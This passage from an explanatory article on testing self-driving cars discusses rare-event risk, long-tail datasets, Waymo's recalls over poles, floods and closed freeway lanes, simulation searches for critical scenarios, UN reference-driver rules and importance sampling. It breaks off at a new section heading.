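| Pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk | 100 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Close cut-in by another car | 10 | 0.001% | 80% | 0.00008 |

The costume scene is the rarest, followed by the cut-in and the pedestrian at dusk. By how dangerous a miss would be, the order is cut-in, costume, dusk. By expected collisions, it is dusk, costume, cut-in. The dusk scene accounts for about 97% of the expected collisions, even though it is the most common of the three and the least dangerous to miss.

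If the developers retrain the network with many more images of dusk and it then misses only 0.001% of these pedestrians, the expected collisions with them fall to 0.0001 per million km. The costume moves to first place, although nothing about it has changed.

A high miss rate alone is not a good guide either. The network misses the costume 50 times as often as the pedestrian at dusk, but before retraining, missing the costume causes only a fortieth as many collisions.

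### A thousand rare things

A car meets the costume only once every 100 million km, but cars also meet people carrying mattresses, horses on motorways and sofas in the fast lane. If there were 1,000 such kinds of encounter, each as rare and as likely to end in a collision as the costume, a car would have about 10 of these encounters per million km, as many as close cut-ins. Together they would cause 0.25 collisions per million km, 25 times as many as the pedestrian at dusk before retraining. The group would be by far the biggest problem, even though each kind is negligible on its own.

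Recorded driving helps little with such a group. There is about a 90% chance that 10 million km of recordings contain no pedestrian in a costume. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call the general problem the "curse of rarity". Safety-critical events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, which makes it hard to train a network to handle these events and to measure how well it does so.

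As a car becomes safer, it takes more ordinary driving to measure the remaining risk. If engineers count n independent collisions, the relative uncertainty of the rate is about 1/√n, so they need 25 collisions to know the rate to within about 20%. At 0.01 collisions per million km, that takes 2.5 billion km. If retraining cuts the rate to 0.0001 per million km, it takes 250 billion km.

This is a strong reason to collect or simulate rare events instead of waiting for them. However, it doesn't show which rare events to test first, because the argument concerns events that are both rare and dangerous, and most rare sights beside a road are harmless.

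### How datasets choose their rare scenes

Several recent datasets claim to cover this long tail of rare events, using different methods to select scenes. For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's engineers started with about 6.4 million miles of driving. Automatic rules and a language model that can process images selected 0.1% of that distance, and people then kept about 30% of the selection, or 0.03% of the original distance. The dataset has 4,021 segments in categories such as construction, cyclists, cut-ins and debris.

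A share of 0.03% is less extreme than it appears. If each selected stretch lasts 20 seconds at 40 km/h, it covers about 220 m, and a car would meet one about every 740 km. A busy taxi would meet several a week. The share also describes all the categories together, not any particular event.

Many of Waymo's rules select scenes for difficulty or danger, such as pedestrians crossing in poor visibility. The rules rely on objects labelled by Waymo's own software, so they could miss the scenes in which the software failed to detect something. A separate search with the language model may recover some of them. To compare datasets, Xu and colleagues had a language model give every scene a "rarity score" from 0 to 100, but the instructions also included complexity and risk.

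*nuReasoning* (2026) also combines rarity and danger in one scale. Its top band, 9 to 10, is for scenarios that are "extremely rare and safety-critical". A model scores candidate clips, and experts accepted about 82% of those it selected. As the paper points out, the resulting mix does not reflect how often such events happen in routine driving. It therefore cannot be used to estimate exposure.

Other datasets calculate rarity from counts. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) and *TaCarla* both use inverse document frequency, a measure from text search. In its basic form, the score of a scene element is

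IDF = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of scenes and n the number that contain the element. In 100,000 scenes, something that appears 10 times scores 9.2 and something that appears 10,000 times scores 2.3. The measure has no connection with danger, so an unusual shop sign can score as highly as a child on the road. *TaCarla* also rescales the scores between the lowest and highest in the dataset, which means that every dataset has a scene with the maximum score, however ordinary it is.

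*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces the KITScenes LongTail dataset, which includes road closures, accidents and bad weather. For other scenes, the dataset uses a cut-off based on nuScenes. Its developers rank the types of scene by frequency, and the types left over once the most common ones make up 80% of the total count as long-tail. Night driving qualifies because 88% of the scenarios, apparently those in nuScenes, took place by day. If the cut-off were based on a dataset recorded almost entirely at night, daytime driving would count as long-tail instead.

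Such datasets are valuable for training and for finding failures. But a network's score on them is an average over scenes that someone chose, and a low score may come from scenes that are common, harmless or both.

### Which rare scenes are worth a test

A rare scenario has high test value if engineers do not know how the system will handle it and the result applies to other scenarios too.

Suppose the 5% miss rate for the costume comes from 2 misses in 40 runs. The true rate could then plausibly be between about 0.6% and 17%, which corresponds to between 0.00003 and 0.00085 expected collisions per million km. The figure for the pedestrian at dusk after retraining, 0.0001, is inside that range, so a few hundred more runs with the costume could change which problem the developers work on next.

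The costume is also more useful as a test if it represents a class of similar cases. If the network misses the person wearing it because the outline of the body is unusual, it will probably also miss someone in a mascot suit or carrying a mattress. This weakness would then affect many of the thousand rare encounters. Engineers can check whether it does by testing the network on ten other people with unusual outlines.

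If the network recognises all ten and fails only on one particular green dragon, the result applies to almost nothing else. A vehicle would encounter that dragon once every 100 million km, so the engineers could reasonably leave it until later.

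## Waymo's recalls over poles, flooded roads and closed lanes

Engineers have to guess in advance which scenarios are worth testing, but recalls show which ones caused problems on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates driverless cars and must file a report with NHTSA when it decides that its driving software had a safety defect. It filed at least eight such reports between February 2024 and November 2026.

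| Recall | Vehicles | Problem | Collisions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction for a towed pickup | 2 |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hitting a utility pole | 1 |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates and chains | 16 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | 0 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into flood water | 0 |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | 0 |
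| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 0 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off against a police officer's signal | 1 |

None of the 20 collisions led to a reported injury. The number of vehicles recalled rises tenfold mainly because the fleet grew, so it doesn't indicate how serious a defect was. The reports are also Waymo's own account of events.

### A pole with a low damage score

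On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. It was travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h), according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), a copy of the report Waymo sent to NHTSA. The car was damaged, but nobody was hurt.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

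- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The report does not define "damage score", but the term suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. A car needs an estimate like this, or it would brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a wall. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 5 to giving up on pulling over, 1 to hitting a bag and 100 to hitting a pole. It should drive over the bag and stop for the pole. If perception gives the pole a score of 1, the planner will treat it like the bag, even though perception has located it correctly.

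The car's own severity weight was therefore wrong. Engineers who used the same weight to search for critical scenarios would have repeated the mistake by ranking a collision with a pole as harmless. A planner-based score such as TIP could also miss the error. If the engineers replaced the pole's detected position with its true one but kept the damage score, the planner would make the same choice and TIP would be zero.

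In its recall filing, Waymo lists the damage score for telephone poles as one of four conditions and enters the cause as "NR", or not reported. The title of The Drive's (2024) article, *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score*, makes the score sound like the whole cause. As a remedy, Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard road edges to the map. All 672 cars had both changes by 6 June.

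*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an automated vehicle safety blog, asks how a low damage score for poles could get through reviews, simulation and road testing. The fourth condition may partly explain this. If a kerb or a rubbish bin usually keeps the car away from a pole, the car can pass thousands of poles safely without the damage score mattering.

The conditions also make the crash rare for a single car, but not for a fleet. Suppose one pole in 1,000 lacks a road edge on the map, one in 50 gets a low score, one in 100 is in the car's path, and one in 5 has nothing else around it. If these are independent, a car hits one of every 25 million poles it passes. A fleet of 672 cars that each pass 1,000 poles a day would hit one about every 37 days.

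### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, another empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The perception system had detected the hazard, so a score that counts missed objects would have counted this as a success.

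Slowing down for a puddle helps the tyres keep their grip, but it doesn't stop a car from floating in deeper water. A car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and has a footprint of 8 m² floats once the water is about 28 cm above its underside, if little leaks in. Cameras and lidar mostly measure the water's surface, and muddy water hides the road underneath, so the car may detect water without measuring its depth.

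The incident happened in San Antonio and injured nobody, Geo News (2026) reported. RTTNews' *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* (2026) also mentions cars stuck in floodwater in Austin and an empty robotaxi that washed into a creek. That could have been fatal if the robotaxi had been carrying a passenger.

From the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. In the simple product of exposure, failure rate and harm, this first remedy reduced exposure, but it didn't change how the cars reacted to water. It may not have been enough, since Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo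 filed the recall, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing it.

### Two explanations for one closed lane

The June 2026 recall is harder to assign to one part of the system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones, along with unspecified "other events". Six happened in Phoenix in April, five of them on one day. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

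Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception error, but Waymo doesn't specify in the filing how much each contributed or what the other hazards were.

The two explanations may not be separable. Suppose the software thinks there is a 20% chance that a lane is closed, and its planner assigns a penalty of 30 points for entering a closed lane and 10 for staying behind a hazard in the open lane. The expected penalty for changing lanes is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the car enters the closed lane. If better perception raises the probability to 90%, the expected penalty becomes 27 and the car stays where it is. If the developers instead raise the penalty for entering a closed lane to 100 and leave perception unchanged,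 the expected penalty becomes 20 and the car also stays.

Either change would have prevented the entry, so it could be attributed to perception or to the planner. A test that replaces perception's output with the ground truth, as PKL and TIP do, would attribute it to perception, because the car would stay in its lane if the planner's input showed that the other lane was closed. If the test changed only the penalty, the entry would be attributed to the planner.

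According to the amended report of 2 July, Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows down when the car may be inside one. The company also improved how it tracks planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

The May 2025 recall also leaves open whether detection or the response to it was at fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions with gates and chains to how the car detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection" (ADS stands for automated driving system), so an engineer could not use either filing to count perception failures.

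### Closed lanes again, and a hidden police officer

The June remedy did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. The last three probably involved the robotaxis that entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

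Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. This deliberately leaves the lanes ahead empty. A perception system could detect and locate every police car correctly and still not recognize that nobody may pass.

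On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then suspended freeway service in its other markets (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

The second November recall followed a crash at an intersection where police were directing traffic. According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the Waymo moved off. It collided with a car that came out from behind a large obstruction.

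This is probably the Austin crash described in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), in which an officer had waved the other car through. The Waymo was travelling at 8 mph. No injuries were reported, but both cars needed towing.

The Waymo had interpreted the signal correctly, so it would probably have passed a test of gesture recognition, but it stopped following the signal once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software similarly lost information in Tempe when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. A test built from single images would miss both faults. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

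### Why conflict metrics would rank these events low

Metrics from traffic-conflict research compare two road users, but many of these events involved only one. A pole, a chain and a flooded lane are not road users, so a search of recordings for conflicts would miss such events.

Engineers could include stationary objects in the filter. TTC to the pole would have been 1.4 s from 5 m away, which is below most thresholds. But any car that parks gets close to a kerb, a hedge or a wall, so the same filter would also return thousands of harmless parking manoeuvres. Ranking the results by severity wouldn't help much, since a collision at 8 mph with no one in the car would be near the bottom.

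A conflict metric can improve as a car wrongly enters a closed lane. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s is 40 m behind a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, giving a TTC of 4 s. If the car moves between the cones into an empty closed lane, TTC becomes infinite. Software that gives too much weight to conflicts with nearby traffic would favour that lane, which is consistent with the planning error in Waymo's filing.

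TTC becomes finite again when there are workers ahead, but at 25 m/s a threshold of 3 s flags them only within 75 m. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 39 m to stop from that speed, so it could still avoid workers in plain view. It may not be able to avoid someone who steps out from behind a parked truck, and people in a closed lane have good reason not to expect traffic.

The low ranking is therefore partly right. Hogan expects that the traffic break would not have ended too badly, because Waymo's cars are good enough at avoiding things. That is plausible for one car on one night. But Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo that sped through a construction zone in May while police chased it, told CBS News that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

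### The same mistake in every car

The first recall shows most clearly why a minor error can matter. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo calls such encounters "exceptionally rare" and both collisions low in severity. It still recalled the software after several discussions with NHTSA, citing the "unique characteristics" of the collisions. Two human drivers hitting the same pickup would have been a coincidence, but the two Waymos ran the same software, so the second was likely to fail once the first had.

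A fleet also meets rare events far more often than a single driver does. If a car meets a badly towed vehicle once every 10 million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait more than 800 years for one. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would meet one about every 17 days.

Shared software also makes errors cluster. Suppose 100 cars pass a lane closure every night. If each is driven by a different person with a 1% chance of misreading the cones, about one car enters the closed lane per night. If all the cars run software that misreads one closure in 100, the long-run average is the same, but on the night of the misreading all 100 cars drive towards the same crew. The average rate doesn't show this difference, which matters to the crew and means that the operator has to stop the whole fleet after the first few cars enter the closed lane.

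A fleet operator can at least update all its cars, which is not possible with human drivers. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood incident and corrected the towing error in every car within about a month.

An update can also spread a new fault. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It caused no known trouble at school buses until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what others intend to do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations and no collisions. Even thorough school bus tests done before the release would have had to be repeated after it.

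Waymo corrected this fault by 17 November 2025. The Straits Times article reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars a year later, because most of the violations it knew of happened after the fix. The old fault may remain, or the cars may be passing buses for another reason.

### What a recall can prove

US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA when it decides that a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In a letter about the gates and chains, NHTSA reminds Waymo that a manufacturer may not then sell or import a vehicle with the defect until the defect is fixed. The rule does not distinguish degrees of risk, so a recall over a pole and a recall over a construction zone have the same legal standing.

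The recall dates don't measure urgency either. Waymo decided on the pole recall 15 days after the crash. It didn't decide on the recall for gates and chains until 1 May 2025, although it had installed its software for them in every car by 26 December 2024.

Some similar failures never led to a recall of their own. Platform Aeronaut also has reports of Waymo cars hitting fallen utility lines at 6 mph in Atlanta in May 2025, at 29 mph in Phoenix that August, at 12 mph in Atlanta that November and at 32 mph in Atlanta in April 2026. In the November collision, the car had slowed and moved left for the line before touching it. None of the eight recalls mentions fallen lines, although a single collision with a pole led to one of them. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The collision has led to federal investigations, but none of the eight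 recalls concerns it.

Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the failure. A dented car or a police chase is hard to overlook, but if a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there may be no complaint and no entry in the car's object list. Waymo does find some failures through its own monitoring, including the first school-bus event, for which the police had issued no citation.

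Waymo has responded to the recalls by saying that its cars crash less than people do. In 2025 it reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, after 100 million driverless miles, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in federal data that the company's crash rate per mile is falling. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

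If these figures are roughly right, the recalls do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. The figures are less informative about closed freeway lanes. Waymo launched its freeway service only in 2025, so the 100 million miles probably include few on freeways, and a car that enters a closed lane without crashing does not change the crash rate.

The June and November recalls list 24 entries with no reported collision, which is also too few to show that the risk of a collision is low. If the entries were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. Seven happened on one day and five on another, so they were not independent, and the uncertainty is larger.

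## Searching simulations for dangerous scenarios

Most of the faults in Waymo's recalls became known only after a car encountered them on the road. A crash in a simulator uses only computing time, so engineers can try to provoke failures before the software is used on the road. They usually use a search program to choose the scenarios, because even a simple manoeuvre has too many variations to simulate them all.

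Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 studies of such methods from 2017 to 2020. In the most common kind, an engineer describes a scenario once and gives each parameter a range. For a car cutting in from the next lane, these might be the gap (5 to 50 m), the speed difference (0 to 40 km/h) and the height of the sun (0 to 60 degrees). The program then repeats four steps:

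1. Choose a value from each range.
2. Simulate the resulting scenario.
3. Score how dangerous it was, for example by the lowest time-to-collision (TTC).
4. Use the score to choose the next values.

Testing every combination of 50 values for each of three parameters would take 125,000 runs. A guided search needs far fewer if the score changes smoothly with the parameters. For example, if the other car is 10 m/s slower, shortening the gap from 30 to 20 m lowers TTC from 3 to 2 s, so the program tries even shorter gaps. Genetic algorithms recombine the parameters of the most dangerous scenarios found so far, while Bayesian optimisation estimates the scores of untested scenarios and runs the most promising ones. Some programs also vary another road user's movement from moment to moment. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a simulated driver or pedestrian earns rewards for making the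 tested car fail.

A search for the highest score tends to find the same crash many times. A hundred crashes with gaps between 8.0 and 8.5 m probably have one cause, so some search programs also reward scenarios that differ from those already found.

Combinatorial testing spreads the runs across different combinations of conditions from the start. Night, rain and dark clothing, each present or absent, give eight combinations, but four runs cover every combination of values for any two conditions: one run with none of the conditions, and one with each pair of them. However, if a network misses a pedestrian only when all three conditions coincide, none of the four runs will reveal the failure.

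### Different scores find different crashes

A search that scores scenarios by TTC may not favor a low sun over a high one. In studies that test only the planner, the simulator supplies the positions of all objects, sometimes with added noise, so the sun's height does not affect the score.

Even a collision can be a poor measure of criticality. One study in the review by Zhang and colleagues treated every collision as critical, but the pedestrian was responsible for some of the crashes it found. Another study allowed only rear-end collisions caused by the tested car, which avoided the question of blame but excluded every other kind of crash.

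Combining scores again requires a common scale. *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (Zipfl, Zöllner and colleagues, 2022) converts metrics to values between 0 and 1 in order to compare roundabouts, motorway merges and intersections, where different metrics work. The formula is e^(−αx), where x is the metric and α is normally 1. With α = 1, a TTC of 1 s and a distance of 1 m both become 0.37, although there is no reason in traffic to treat them as equally dangerous. The results of a search that used the combined value would depend on the choice of α.

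Zhang and colleagues sort the scores by whether a scenario is critical for one particular system or for most systems, and by whether it is likely to cause harm or only a malfunction.

| | Critical for one implementation | Critical for most implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause harm | The tested software crashes or comes close to crashing | Little free road remains; the situation often precedes recorded accidents |
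| Likely to cause a malfunction | The tested network misses or misclassifies an object; similar networks disagree | The scene is complex; the video frame is hard to predict |

Heavy fog is critical for most camera-based detectors, but a pedestrian whom one network misses because of her coat may be critical only for that network, and only until it is retrained. The dangerous scenes that Seyam and colleagues generated against one network were much less useful for training another. A manufacturer looking for bugs should therefore probably search with its own current software. A regulator that wants one set of tests for all systems needs scenarios that are hard for most of them, though these will miss weaknesses specific to individual systems.

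The lower row of the table contains the stand-in measures for perception. Counting a network's errors is the most direct, but requires ground truth. Engineers can avoid the need for labels by running several similar networks on the same image and looking for disagreement in their output. However, this method misses errors that all the networks share. For example, if only one of three networks misses a pedestrian in 10 of 1,000 images, and all three miss a pedestrian in another 4, a search for disagreement can find the 10 images but not the 4, where having several networks would not have helped. Networks trained on the same data are especially likely to make the same errors.

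Complexity scores come from experts' experience or from a model trained to judge scenes. A crowded junction in the rain would score highly, although a network may handle it well because its training data contain thousands of them. Mill Avenue on the night of the Tempe crash would probably have scored low because the road was dry and lit, with one pedestrian. Predictability, the measure Bolte and colleagues used, would give higher priority to sudden movements than to a person walking steadily across the road.

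### Scenarios that nobody survives, and scenarios that everybody does

A search that maximises danger tends to find crashes that no system could avoid. If a pedestrian steps out 1 m in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches her in 0.07 seconds, whatever the network does. Engineers learn nothing about perception from this scenario, even though it is the most dangerous one in the search range.

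In the following example, two cars travel at 50 km/h and brake at 8 m/s². One car's perception stack leads to braking 0.3 seconds after a pedestrian appears, and the other's leads to braking after 1 second.

| Pedestrian appears at | Impact speed, fast stack | Impact speed, slow stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 10 m | 36 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 20 m | No impact | 35 km/h |
| 40 m | No impact | No impact |

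Running the scenario at 1 m or 40 m does not help to choose between the stacks. At 20 m, only the slow stack causes a collision. At 10 m, both do, so a score that records only whether a crash happened would rate them equally. But the fast stack reduces the impact speed by 14 km/h, which may affect the pedestrian's chance of surviving.

The most informative distance also depends on what the engineers already know. If they had measured both reaction times precisely, they could calculate every row of the table without running any simulations. But if the slow stack sometimes reacts in 0.3 seconds and sometimes in 1 second, depending on the light, repeated runs at 20 m would show how often it reacts late.

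Most studies in the review that let other road users change their movement over time do not consider whether the tested car could have avoided the crash. One exception looked for collisions that were almost avoidable. Another generated only scenarios in which a safe response was guaranteed to exist, as long as disturbances stayed within set limits. Both approaches discard the pedestrian at 1 m, but they need a standard for what is avoidable.

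### A reference driver who brakes in time

UN Regulation 157 uses a simulated human driver to determine which collisions an automated car must avoid. The regulation, adopted in 2021, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. The text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) includes guidance on three critical situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. If a model of a "competent and careful" driver avoids the collision in a scenario, that scenario is considered preventable, and the automated car must avoid the collision too.

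In the model, the driver notices a cut-in once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes a fixed 0.4 s to assess the risk, 0.75 s to start braking and 0.6 s to reach the full deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other at a steady 40 km/h, these figures imply that the driver needs a gap of about 10 m to avoid a collision, so a collision is preventable when the other car cuts in 12 m ahead but not when it cuts in 8 m ahead.

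The guidance offers a second model, in which the driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. This driver never brakes harder than 6 m/s², but does not take a separate 0.4 s to assess the risk. If both drivers notice the other car at the same moment, the first cannot prevent a crash after a cut-in at 9 m, but the second just can, with comfortable braking of 4 m/s². The choice of model can therefore determine whether the same crash counts against the manufacturer.

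Researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre developed the second model and compared it with three others, including one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) reports that anticipation considerably reduces the number of unpreventable scenarios, and that the researchers' own model classified real traffic best. A stricter reference driver is probably better for safety, but a comparison by people who had not developed one of the models would be more neutral.

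In the copy published by the legal database Lexploria, the binding part of the regulation adds that the car must avoid a cut-in collision only if, among other things, the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For conditions the regulation does not specify, the car must reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human could.

Such a test is useful for evaluating perception because the reference driver always notices a deviation of 0.375 m. If low sun hides the other car from the camera and the automated car hits it, the crash still counts as preventable. But a real driver facing the same sun might need longer than the model's 0.4 s. The guidance mentions lighting and weather only as parameters that testers could add, and gives no reaction times for a dazzled driver. Its three situations also involve vehicles on a motorway, not pedestrians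 on a city street. UNECE expects automated cars to avoid some crashes that the model counts as unpreventable, so a car that passes every preventable scenario may still perform worse than its sensors allow.

### What the new UN rules require

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including those in cars, trucks and buses. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the regulation as number 185. The United States, Canada and China are not part of the agreement behind it, but they supported identical rules under a separate agreement. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

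The benchmark is still a human driver. UN News (2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) gives the January draft's wording as "competent and careful", as in Regulation 157.

However, the method of proving safety has changed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the forum's March 2026 session, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. The parallel global rules, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), require virtual, track and real-world testing to support the safety case.

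This is reasonable for systems that may drive anywhere from a motorway to a school street, because three traffic situations could not represent that range. It also leaves more to the manufacturer's judgement. A company that searches for critical scenarios will probably have to justify its score, its parameter ranges and its idea of a competent driver, and two companies could defend different choices. Guidance on the rules was still in draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers performance in critical situations and the credibility of simulations.

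### From a biased search back to a crash rate

A safety case needs an estimate of how often the car will crash, and a search can't provide one directly. If 300 of 1,000 simulated scenarios end in a collision, that 30% is a poor estimate of the crash rate on real roads, because the search was designed to find collisions.

Importance sampling corrects for this. Engineers decide in advance how much more often to run dangerous scenarios than they would occur on the road. They then give each run a weight, its true probability divided by its probability in the test:

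estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ p(x) / q(x)

Here n is the number of runs, and the sum covers only the runs x that ended in a crash. The true probability of the scenario is p(x), and q(x) is the probability that the test selects it.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 cut-ins is very close, and the car crashes in 5% of these and in none of the others. The true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000 cut-ins. If engineers simulated 1,000 cut-ins with very close ones as rare as they are on the road, they would probably see no crashes. If they make half of the 1,000 runs very close, they can expect 25 crashes in those 500 runs. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 25 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. At the road frequency, they would need about 500,000 runs to see 25 crashes.

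Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues applied this idea to whole stretches of traffic in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these mattered most, and weighted the results to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased. They tested a real automated car on a track with simulated traffic around it, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. Measuring a rate of 0.01 crashes per million km takes 2.5 billion km of driving, which a speed-up of that size would reduce to between 25,000 and 2.5 million km.

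The method is reliable only if the engineers know roughly where the danger is. In the cut-in example, suppose the car also crashes once in an ordinary cut-in, because a reflection on the other car caused a perception error. Ordinary cut-ins have a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, so this single crash adds 0.002 to the estimate and makes it 41 times as high. If the crash does not occur in these 1,000 runs, the estimate looks precise but leaves out the risk from such reflections. Perception failures are particularly likely to cause this problem, because they can happen when the traffic looks harmless.

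### True probabilities and rendered images

The formula needs p(x), which nobody knows well for perception. Traffic recordings show how often cars cut in at 10 m, but seldom how often they do so with the sun 5 degrees above the horizon and dirt on the lens. Any error in p(x) carries over to the result. If very close cut-ins are twice as common as the engineers believe, the true crash rate in the example is also twice their estimate.

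Treating the conditions as independent can further distort estimates of how often they coincide. Suppose the sun is low during 2% of driving and a pedestrian is crossing during 5% of it. If these are independent, they coincide during 0.1% of driving. If both are more common during the morning commute, the true share could be 0.3%. In one large group of studies in the review, only 9 of 45 used realistic distributions for their parameters. The rest treated every value in a range as equally likely, which is acceptable for finding failures but not for calculating how often they happen.

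The other open question is whether a network fails on rendered images the same way it does on real ones. Zhang and colleagues found no study of camera-based functions that checked whether scenes identified as critical in simulation were also critical in the real world. The traffic that Feng and Liu's team simulated raises the same question, because a real camera can't see a simulated car. Unless testers render the car into the sensor data, the test bypasses perception.

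More recent work suggests that a network's failure on an artificial image may have nothing to do with the hazard in it. In the 2025 experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, a different camera was probably enough to make ordinary German streets unfamiliar to a network. Rendered images could be unfamiliar for equally irrelevant reasons. Editing software can also make unintended changes, such as deleting parked cars in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. Neither study measured how many simulated failures are false.

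A simulator can reproduce the network's real failure rate and still mislead engineers about which scenes are dangerous. Suppose engineers film 1,000 real scenes and recreate each one in the simulator. The network misses a pedestrian in 10 of the real scenes and 10 of the simulated ones, so the simulator appears accurate. But if only 2 of these scenes are the same, engineers searching the simulator would find 8 harmless scenes and miss 8 dangerous ones. They would have to compare the failures scene by scene, and repeat the comparison after retraining the network. According to UN News, the new UN rules require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria. For perception, a scene-by-scene comparison would be strong evidence of credibility.

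Engineers can avoid rendering by running the automated driving software in the background while a person drives the car. The software receives real sensor data, and engineers compare its planned path with what the driver does. In the review, Zhang and colleagues describe such a method for finding situations that are risky for the software but not for people. Events occur at their natural frequency, so risky ones remain rare. Because the software never controls the car, engineers still need a simulation to find out whether its plan would have led to a crash.

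### Starting from causes

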